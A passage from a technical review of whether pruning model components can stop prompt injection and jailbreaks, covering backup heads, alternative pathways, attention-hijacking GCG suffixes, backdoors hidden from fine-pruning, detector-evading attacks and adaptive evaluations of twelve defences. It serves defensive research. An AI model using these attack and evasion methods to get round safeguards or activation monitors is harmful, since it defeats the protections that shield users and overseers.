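Here *m* is the midpoint between the two values, Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

Every ordinary ablation is also a point on this line, but the researcher doesn't choose which one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. The ablation was meant to remove the evidence for "true", but it gives the later layers stronger evidence for "false" than the false statement would. The dose also varies between pairs of statements. Even mean ablation, which is neutral on average when the reference set is balanced, can be far from neutral on single prompts.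 For one of the IOI name movers, it gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs. The paper attributes part of the apparent noise in self-repair to these uncontrolled doses.

For each later unit, the team then measured how much of the model's margin between the right and wrong verdicts depended on it at each dose. The result was roughly a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

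The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the unit depends on the core. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B had a fitted own value of −0.195 and a γ of −0.653. On the fitted line, its contribution in the intact model is −0.85, which works against the right verdict. Its contribution is −0.20 at a dose of zero and +0.46 at a dose of −1, where it supports the verdict. An experiment with only the two end points would make this neuron look like an inactive backup that had become active.

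Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for models in general, because the team picked units whose output raises or lowers words related to truth and falsehood.

If units switched on, their contributions should stay flat until the core's signal had fallen far enough, and then rise. To check, the team fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear, because the new doses lay between the old ones and a simple curve through the same three points predicted them better. Each measurement was also an average over roughly 500 prompt pairs, so it could rise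 smoothly even if a unit switched on at a different dose for each prompt. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer fitted.

The team also checked whether LayerNorm rescaling could explain the results, and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three example units they examined. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the team swapped in another activation instead of deleting one, so the residual stream need not shrink. The paper says that deletion experiments still have to control for rescaling. Pruning is deletion, so the 30% figure is the relevant one for a defender who prunes.

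### Are the backups really dormant?

The dose paper repeated its test on IOI, using two name movers as the core. The swap could reach ten later heads in the published circuit. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. Five of the seven were backup name movers, so the paper concludes that their well-known response is the release of a coupling that was already active.

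Results from Gong and colleagues partly support this. They reduced the name movers' output in steps and measured how much further the logit difference fell when they also ablated a backup head. The average drop was 0.047 with the name movers intact, and 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of their output removed. The drop grew almost linearly and was above zero even with the name movers intact, so these backups were never fully dormant, at least on average.

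The two papers report different results for one head, L10H6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. In the dose experiments, its slope was within two standard errors of zero. Both results could be right, since the first test used deletion and measured direct effect, while the second used swapping and measured total effect. But a head can therefore look like a backup in one test and not in another.

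The word "counterweight" is also a little misleading for the backup heads, which as a group favour the right name even in the intact model. A negative slope is equally consistent with a head that helps more when the name movers are gone and a unit that actively opposes the answer. For a defender, the important number is "own", the contribution that remains when the core is neutral. This number is negative for the Gemma neuron, so the neuron wouldn't sustain the behaviour by itself, but a head that can still find the name in the text and copy it could.

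The dose law probably doesn't overturn Rushing and Nanda's conclusion. It describes how much a unit's contribution changes with the core's signal, but gives little information about the mechanism behind the change. Erasure neurons, copy suppression and a head that reads a "task complete" signal could all produce a line with a negative slope. The paper allows that some components may do nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Its main experiments also cover only one task, with the answer read from one token.

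### Why testing components one at a time misses backups

Suppose a model's tendency to obey a planted request for a pancake recipe has a strength of 10. Component A normally produces it. Component B supplies 8 if A is missing and nothing otherwise. Component C contributes nothing in either case.

| Components removed | Strength of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 8 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 10 |
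| A and C | 8 |
| A and B | 0 |

A defender who ablates one component at a time gives A a score of 2 and both B and C a score of 0. The defender prunes A, and the behaviour remains at 8. The scores don't distinguish B from C, or from the hundreds of other components that don't matter. Gradients don't help, because while A is working, a small change in B's output has no effect either.

Gong and colleagues prove this in general form, using a backup that perfectly replaces the lost component. They construct this backup and an irrelevant component to have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. Any score that uses only these three quantities for each component must therefore rank the two equally.

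Their remedy, conditional co-ablation, is to test each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of primary components. For a candidate *u* and a primary set *P*, the score is

growth(*u*) = *E*(*z*ₚ − *z*ₚ₊ᵤ) − *E*(*z* − *z*ᵤ)

where *z* stands for the model's logits and the subscripts show what has been removed. *E* measures the size of a change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely, and averages it over the test prompts. In the pancake example, removing B changes the strength by 0 while A is present and by 8 once A is gone, so B's score is high. C's is zero. Subtracting the effect in the intact model matters because some heads have large effects in both conditions and aren't backups at all.

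The search needs only about two runs over the prompts per candidate and no gradients. With 48 prompts, scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues had a published list of backups to compare with only for IOI in GPT-2 small. They gave their method, conditional co-ablation, the three name movers and used it to rank the other 141 heads. They measured the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Single ablation scored 0.603, and the best standard method that uses the intact model, a gradient method called AtP*, scored 0.665. Conditional co-ablation averaged only about 0.40 when given other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so its high score depends on removing the right heads first.

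The ranking would be less useful to a defender than its AUC of 0.941 suggests, because only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads, and six were in the top 20. But after the name movers were removed, holding the top eight heads at their normal outputs hurt task performance more than holding the eight known backups at theirs, so some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list.

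The team used a version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test to check whether the top eight heads supplied something missing from the known circuit. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by amounts that differed by 0.47 between the full model and a circuit without the backups. The team calls this gap incompleteness. Adding the top eight heads cut it to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.50 after adding random heads. But a simpler score, based only on effects after the removal, cut the gap to 0.18 while identifying just one of the known backups, so a small gap is weak evidence that the search has found the right heads.

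A defender would care most about whether the behaviour disappears. With the name movers and the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation removed, GPT-2 small still chose the right name 77.9% of the time. Removing the name movers and all eight known backups left it at 71.4%. Removing the eight heads that AtP* ranked highest, none of which is a known backup, brought it down to 18.0%, but disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much as removing the top eight from conditional co-ablation. Gong and colleagues count this result against AtP* because they want to reproduce the effect of removing the known backups. A defender who wants the behaviour gone and can accept more disturbance to other predictions might prefer AtP*.

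The proof also does not rule out some methods that use the intact model, because it covers only scores that treat each component separately. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, and got an AUC of 0.93. The heads this picked out were a worse match for the known backups when the team removed them, but the method can serve as a first pass because it needs no ablation.

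Outside IOI, the advantage of conditional co-ablation is much smaller. The team tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeating a random sequence of tokens. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, then ten more heads chosen by each method. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ten random heads in all eight models. However, single ablation chose more damaging heads than conditional co-ablation in three models, and AtP* did about as well on average. In a separate set of 12 tests on GPT-2 small, the score agreed with a direct measurement of each head's repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

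All of this assumes the defender already knows the primary components. If the first list is wrong, the defender will search for backups to the wrong components. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. A defender could repeat the search after each round of pruning, since removing one set of backups may expose another, but Gong and colleagues don't show how many rounds this would take or what would be left of the model.

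### The inputs used for the search

The growth score is an average over the prompts the defender supplies. In the main IOI test, these were 96 versions of one sentence with different names, places and objects, and the team looked only at the prediction after the last word. Two other sentence patterns gave AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92, so the ranking doesn't depend on one exact wording. Both patterns were still short English sentences about one person giving something to another.

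It would help to find backups from the weights alone, without running prompts, and the dose paper has a partial method. It compares the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later unit reads. Units with a better match tended to have a larger γ, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four chat models. But the match doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it misses influence that travels through attention patterns. The method also requires knowing the core, which the team confirmed by running the model on prompts.

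So a prompt-based search can miss a backup that works only on inputs the defender didn't include. Suppose the pancake model has a fourth component, D, which replaces A when the planted request is in French. On English prompts, removing D changes nothing, whether or not A is present, so D's growth score is zero, like C's. The defender prunes A and B, repeats the search on the English prompts and finds no more backups, because D would show up only in a search on French text.

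## How could a chosen input get past a removed component?

In the pancake example, component D kept the planted request working in French after the defender had pruned A and B. A removal can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. Self-repair happens on the same input, so a defender can check for it by rerunning the same prompts. With an alternative pathway, a different input produces the behaviour through components the defender never removed, which may work exactly as before. Only a search over inputs will find such a pathway. Relearning takes further training, so the defender has to retrain the model to see how quickly the ability returns.

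An attacker who can only choose inputs cannot retrain the model, and doesn't need self-repair if there is an alternative pathway. Self-repair and an alternative pathway can also occur together, since compensation varies widely between inputs.

### The defender's average and the attacker's maximum

Let *h*(*x*, *S*) be the harm the model does on input *x* after the defender removes a set of components *S*, and let *U*(*S*) be how well the model still does its ordinary work. The defender has test inputs drawn from some distribution *D*, such as a collection of known attacks, and can accept a utility loss of at most *ε*. The defender's problem is to choose *S* so as to

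minimise E[*h*(*x*, *S*)] for *x* drawn from *D*, with *U*(∅) − *U*(*S*) ≤ *ε*

where E stands for the average and ∅ means that nothing has been removed. The attacker then faces a fixed *S* and can pick any *x* from *X*, the set of all inputs the system accepts. The attacker's problem is to

maximise *h*(*x*, *S*) over all *x* in *X*

A defence can stop every random attack drawn from *D* and still do badly against attacks that someone chooses. If 1,000 random attacks from *D* all fail, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of attacks from *D* would succeed. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives a formula for how many random inputs a stricter guarantee takes. With 31,236 inputs, a tester has a 99.9% chance of finding a ceiling that 99.9% of inputs from *D* stay under. The ceiling doesn't cover the other 0.1% or any input that *D* never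 produces, and an attacker can search for both.

### A toy model with two pathways

Suppose a model obeys a planted request for a pancake recipe whenever the strength of the behaviour reaches 5. Pathway P responds to requests worded as orders, and pathway Q responds to requests that the text only implies. An input drives P to a degree *p* and Q to a degree *q*, both between 0 and 1, and

strength = 10*p* + 10*q*

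with a term dropping out if the defender removes its pathway. All of the defender's test inputs are direct orders, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.1.

| Input | Strength with nothing removed | With P removed | With P and Q removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test input (*p* = 1, *q* = 0.1) | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Chosen input (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.9) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Removing P lowers the attack success rate on the test set from 100% to 0%, but the chosen input still works as strongly as before. The model has no self-repair, because Q contributes 1 on the test input and 9 on the chosen input whether or not P is there.

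For the same reason, Gong and colleagues' search for backups wouldn't find Q, whose growth score is zero on every input. Plain ablation would reveal Q, but only on an input like the chosen one.

The attacker doesn't have to know that P and Q exist. An attacker who can measure the strength can start from a test input, see the strength rise from 1 to 2 when a change of wording raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.2, and keep changing the wording until the behaviour returns at *q* = 0.5. An attacker who sees only whether the model obeyed gets no such guidance below the threshold and has a much harder search. The toy model also assumes that Q exists and that some real text can activate it strongly, and both assumptions need to be tested by experiment for a given language model.

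### What a removal has to cut

To prevent the behaviour, *S* must contain at least one component of every pathway that an allowed input can use to produce it. One component per pathway is enough, so if all the pathways share a component, removing that one is sufficient. If they don't, the defender may be unable to block every pathway within the utility limit. For example, if removing P lowers utility by 1 point, removing Q lowers it by 15 and the defender can accept a loss of only 5, then no permitted choice of *S* stops the chosen input.

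Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved a general version of this condition in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's output, within a set tolerance, while the rest of the network is held fixed. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. They proved that the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that includes at least one component from every faithful circuit. Finding this set is NP-complete, though solvers can often find it in practice, and listing every circuit in a large language model is harder.

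The theorem also requires that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and real networks can break this rule. Hadad and colleagues give a toy circuit of six parts that takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts are 1. One part copies *x*₂, two copy *x*₁, two report whether the inputs differ, and the last is always 0. The matching pairs cancel, so the circuit outputs *x*₂. If a defender silences the part that copies *x*₂, the output is always 0 and the removal appears to have worked. If the defender then silences one part from each pair, the remaining parts no longer cancel and the circuit outputs *x*₂ again. Transformers also contain components that cancel others, such as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, so a defender can't assume that pruning more is always safer.

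### Circuits tested on unusual inputs

The clearest measurements of how far results on individual inputs can differ from the average come from tests of published circuits. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept the circuit, where a defender would remove it, and resample-ablated everything else. They then measured how far the output moved from the full model's. A large gap means that components outside the circuit matter on that input, and a defender who pruned only the circuit would leave them in place.

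uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three circuits, each on a million pairs of an input and a replacement input. They measured the gap by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. For a circuit that predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function, the average was 3.91 and the maximum 12.07. The third circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, held up much better. Its maximum was 5.31, and even in the ten worst cases its top prediction matched the model's.

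The IOI circuit did worst on sentences in which the gift was a kiss or a necklace. The paper considers it plausible that other parts of the model are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active around romantic objects. That would be a real example of pathway Q. But an average of 5.15 is already high, so the circuit also fit typical pairs poorly, in a test that mixed sentences about different places and objects. The replacement input also contributed heavily to some of the worst cases. In seven of the ten worst documentation cases, the same replacement input pushed the model toward "file", a word that didn't appear in the original. All the inputs came from fixed templates, with only eight possible gifts in IOI, and nobody searched for worse ones.

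Hadad and colleagues found a similar weakness in small image classifiers. Of the circuits that matched the network on sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful throughout a small region around those inputs. Circuits found with a verifier, a program that proves a property for every input in a region, were all faithful throughout and only slightly larger. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with under half a second for a sampled one. Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, and a region of slightly altered images is far simpler than the set of all possible text.

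Unlearning provides evidence about whole answers. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, used 12 methods to make Llama-3.1-8B forget people such as Stephen King. They then asked one-step questions, such as who wrote *The Shining*, and multi-step questions, such as who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Averaged over the methods, the model still correctly answered 20.1% of one-step questions, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions. Before unlearning, it did worse on three-step questions, answering 84.1% correctly compared with 98.6% of one-step questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also reports, for five unlearning methods, that forgotten facts were often easier to recover through multi-step questions.

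Shah and colleagues looked for the reason by decoding the model's activations layer by layer. On a direct question, the model mostly identified the author in its middle layers. On a two-step question, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning may therefore disrupt the layers that direct questions rely on and leave the indirect route usable, though Shah and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Their own results suggest that it is incomplete. One of the 12 methods changes only the prompt, not the weights, yet its figures rose in the same way, from 14.7% for one step to 28.5% for three. None of the 12 methods prunes components. The study is good evidence that a removal can pass direct tests and fail indirect ones, but weaker evidence that untouched components are the reason.

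### What jailbreaks change inside the model

If jailbreaks work through alternative pathways, successful ones should change the path of the computation more than failed ones do. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with 30 pairs of prompts, each a harmless request and a hand-written jailbreak. For each prompt, they built a graph of which internal features influenced which others. They then measured how much each of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed in strength under the jailbreak. This change, which they call path rerouting, correlated with attack success (*r* = 0.461, *p* = 0.010). Three simpler measures, including how many features the jailbreak suppressed, did not correlate significantly with success.

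Only four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded, so a different result on one or two prompts could change the correlation a lot. Three of the four were among ten prompts that led from a harmless topic to a harmful one, and within that group the correlation was 0.865. The team also tried another 500 pairs with unrelated topics, and the measure came out as exactly zero for every pair, including 42 successful attacks. The two graphs in each pair had no paths in common to compare, so the measure was undefined and the larger sample couldn't confirm or refute the finding. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a model that answers a request is bound to compute something different from one that refuses.

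Wagle and colleagues then tried to stop the four successful jailbreaks by silencing the three features that each jailbreak had activated most strongly. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. They attribute this to redundancy and compensation among features. But the three features accounted for only about 15% of the newly activated total, so the attacks may have still worked simply because the rest was untouched. They mention signs that related features compensated but give no data on them.

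Studies of attention provide more data, and they examine attacks found by search. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, ran GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to a request, on 100 harmful requests against four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the model's attention to the request just before it replied, relative to its attention when the request stood alone. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so the extra text alone can't explain the fall. Two other kinds of attack showed the same pattern, one that refines the text around the request and one that puts many examples before it.

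Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, generated 1,200 GCG suffixes against Gemma2-2B and examined attention at the final template tokens, a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output at the last of these tokens came from the suffix, and almost none came from the harmful request. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate this output more (a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was clearest).

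These experiments show that a search over text can change which information reaches a model's later layers. A defender who ranks components by their activity on plainly worded requests is therefore measuring them under conditions that an attacker can change. The experiments used unpruned models, so they don't show an attack getting around a pruned component.

### When attacks share a bottleneck

The same experiments give the best reason to think removal could work. If P and Q both fed into a final component R, removing R would block every input, and the defender wouldn't need to know about Q. Ben-Tov and colleagues found something like R. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the final template tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, almost all of the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. Copying the attention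 output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made the failed attack succeed in most cases.

A defender can't use this block directly, because it requires knowing which tokens are the suffix. Harmless instructions pass through the same template tokens, so blocking everything would stop the model from responding to its user. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore reduced only the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to those tokens, to a tenth of their normal size. They tested this on 1,500 jailbreak prompts for each model, chosen so that about 60% worked without the defence. The success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma2-2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about 2 points.

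These are good results for such a small change, but the team tested the defence on suffixes it had already optimised against undefended models. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for a new suffix, perhaps one that spreads its influence over more than 1% of the contributions, and the team didn't test this. Attackers can also use the same discovery. When the team rewarded suffixes for drawing attention from the template tokens, the average share of requests that a suffix unlocked on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.1% to 9.5%.

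Hu and colleagues proposed a different defence, which concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens of the prompt. They too tested it on jailbreaks that had already succeeded. A component that all known attacks use is a promising one to remove, but they all use it partly because attackers have not yet had a reason to avoid it. For a defender, the component is a real bottleneck only if attacks optimised after its removal also fail.

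### Attackers who planned for pruning

Researchers have already tested pruning against adaptive attackers in another field. The face-recognition experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Fine-Pruning* by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), which also covers networks that recognise spoken digits and traffic signs. In each case, an untrustworthy trainer had hidden a backdoor in the network. The defender ran the network on clean inputs and pruned the least active neurons, stopping when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about 4%. The backdoor's success rate dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

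Liu and colleagues then considered a trainer who expected the network to be pruned. Such a trainer could concentrate the backdoor in the neurons that clean inputs use and leave the inactive neurons as decoys, which pruning would remove first. In the face network, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before.

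The defender then fine-tuned the pruned network on clean data. This changed the shared neurons enough to cut the backdoor's success rate to 0% for face and speech recognition and 37% for traffic signs, with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning alone had left the original speech backdoor working 44% of the time, so the defence needed both pruning and fine-tuning.

These attackers controlled the training and could choose which neurons carried the backdoor. Someone who can only send text to a language model has a harder task, because they have to find a pathway that training happened to leave. But the defender would be making a similar mistake by pruning according to a rule measured on their own inputs, which the attacker can anticipate.

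Later work suggests that wanted and unwanted behaviour can overlap even when the attacker doesn't plan for pruning. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) examined image networks with six standard backdoors and found filters (small groups of weights) that contributed to both the backdoor and normal accuracy. Pruning a shared filter reduces normal accuracy, however well the defender ranks the filters. Some more advanced attacks also produced backdoor filters with weights so small that the filters were hard to tell from ones that do nothing.

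## How is a defence tested against an attacker who adapts to it?

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay published attacks, such as the fixed injections in AgentDojo. Testers can also search for new attacks on the undefended model and try them on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, they search against the defended model itself, using whatever the attacker knows about the defence. Ben-Tov et al. and Hu et al. tested their attention defences only on jailbreaks that had already worked on undefended models, which is an easier test than an adaptive attack.

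Of these, only an adaptive attack properly tests whether a pruned model has other usable pathways. In the toy model with pathways P and Q, an attacker searching on the undefended model can find that a direct order works and stop there, but a direct order relies on P and fails once P is removed. An attacker searching on the model without P can make progress only through Q.

If a replayed or transferred attack works on a pruned model, the defence has failed. If the attack doesn't work, it may have depended on the pruned pathway, or it may have fitted the original weights so closely that almost any change to them would have broken it.

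### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team used four families of attack. They consider gradients unreliable for finding text, and used a gradient method, GCG, against only one defence. For reinforcement learning, they had a second language model write an attack, receive the reply and a score, and try again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per test case. Training then adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour what had scored well. The team also gave this model the methods section of the defence's paper.

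The third family was an evolutionary search. It kept a pool of candidate injections, used a language model to rewrite the promising ones, and could query the defended system up to 800 times per case. Finally, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Prompts that stress the user's task or forbid harm | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
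| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta-SecAlign 96% |
| Separate models that filter inputs or outputs | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't meant to know | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks and models, so the table can't be used to rank them. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker switched it to.

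The most striking results were for two prompting defences: Spotlighting, which marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside content. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, and the evolutionary search raised this to above 95%. But the 1% is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made little difference even to the fixed attack, which worked 28% of the time with it and 30% without it. The search needed a median of 14 queries with Spotlighting and 13 without.

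MELON is a better example of what an attacker gains by adapting. It runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. When the attacker didn't know about this check, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B. Success rose to 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the check, because the search found injections that took effect only in the real run.

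The search was less effective on GPT-5 Mini, where it succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test this. People did better than the search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on every scenario, though many people had worked on each. Of the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

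None of the 12 defences removed components. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model so that its internal activations are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. Circuit Breakers was first tested too weakly. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the original evaluation included an attack on the input vectors, and Schwinn and Geisler needed only three changes to that attack to reach 100% success on both released models.

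A low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence for pruning, as it is for any defence. But success rates measured against prompts and external filters don't apply to pruning, because those defences leave everything that produces the unwanted behaviour inside the model. Pruning removes some of it, and could in principle remove enough to stop every text attack.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Later results are mostly consistent with those of Nasr and colleagues, though the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attackers could revise an injection after seeing what the defended agent did. The best attack's success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, but by only 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. *AutoDojo*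 (2026) optimised injections on a small budget. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the optimised ones succeeded against it.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for agents that operate websites. Their attacker knew how each defence worked but couldn't see its weights, and had at most ten rounds of feedback per page. The attacker still succeeded about 92% of the time on average, across 10 defence configurations for one type of agent and 11 for another.

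A model that resists an attacker trained on other models can still fail against a stronger attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an attacking system that the security company Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran it unchanged on newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 19.47% of attempts and at least once in 36 scenarios.

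The evidence closest to pruning comes from detectors that read a model's internal activations. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a term to the GCG objective that rewarded suffixes for looking harmless to the detector. Averaged over four detectors, the attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped detection 60% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B. One detector, which checked a few layers for signs of refusal, caught 4% of the attacks on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna. The team concludes that the attacks had moved the harmful signal to parts of the network that the detector didn't monitor. A defender who prunes only the components that matter on known attacks could have the same problem.

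The team's own detector, which follows a prompt through every layer, was an exception and held the combined rate to 17% and 13%, but the same team designed the attack on it. The detector also uses rankings, which have no useful gradient, so the attack had to optimise a substitute, and a better substitute might make the attack stronger.

Defences outside the model have held up best. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, using an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before sending it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, though looking for a known secret is much easier than recognising harmful advice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM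 Agents* (2026) found that 4.2% of fixed attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones succeeded against one external defence, but it describes these results as preliminary and has a sample size of three. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against such defences. These defences suit only some tasks. None of these results support pruning, which relies on the model itself.

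### What a fair test of a pruned model would report

In a fair test, researchers would state whether the attacker saw only text, the logits or the weights, what the attacker knew about the pruning, and how many queries and restarts the search was allowed. They would also run the same search on the unpruned model, because if it fails there too, its failure on the pruned model is no evidence that the pruning worked. The search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a failure with a defence in place would have been evidence for that defence.

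The attacker's objective has to suit the pruned model. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models could begin a harmful answer and then go back to refusing, so the score should cover the whole answer. It should also give partial credit for near misses. Nasr and colleagues used a critic model that rated each attempt from 1 to 10 and gave written feedback.

Any such score can mislead. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

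The test should report how useful the successful outputs were, as well as whether the model refused. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against a defence called SAGE, in which the model judges a request before answering it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded at least once on 67 requests, but only 24 produced specific, usable detail. On Gemma-2-9B, the numbers were 15 and 1. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating requests unchanged appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the answers were checked only for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% when a model judged the answers, and to 42% in an informal review by hand. Checking usefulness matters even more for pruning, because it can leave a model that neither refuses nor makes sense.

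An evaluation should measure utility loss on the same pruned model as the attacks and report the two together. With the PIGuard filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's tasks, down from 74% without it, so part of the filter's relatively good security came from blocking legitimate work.

Finally, a test of pruning needs a control that removes random components, because random removal can also weaken a behaviour, as it did with induction in GPT-2-large. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time on the original model, 20% after the defender prunes 50 chosen heads, and 30% after someone prunes 50 random heads from the same layers. Most of the improvement would come from general damage, or from breaking attacks that depended on the exact weights. At least one control should lose about as much utility as the defended model, and the adaptive search should be run separately on each control.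 Otherwise, the test would compare new attacks on the defended model with old attacks on the control.

### No successes in 100 tries

Suppose an attack fails in all 100 trials. If each trial has the same chance *p* of success and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the defender can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. A rate of 1% would produce 100 failures in a row more than a third of the time. But an attacker with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 200 tries with probability

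1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A defence could therefore easily pass a test of 100 trials and still fail against most attackers who can try 200 times.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. In practice, some requests are much easier to get through than others. If half of all requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 200 attempts per request will succeed on only about 49% of requests. Successes against Claude Sonnet 5 were clustered in this way. With a uniform 0.3% chance and 200 independent attempts per scenario, about 18 of the 40 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 7 did.

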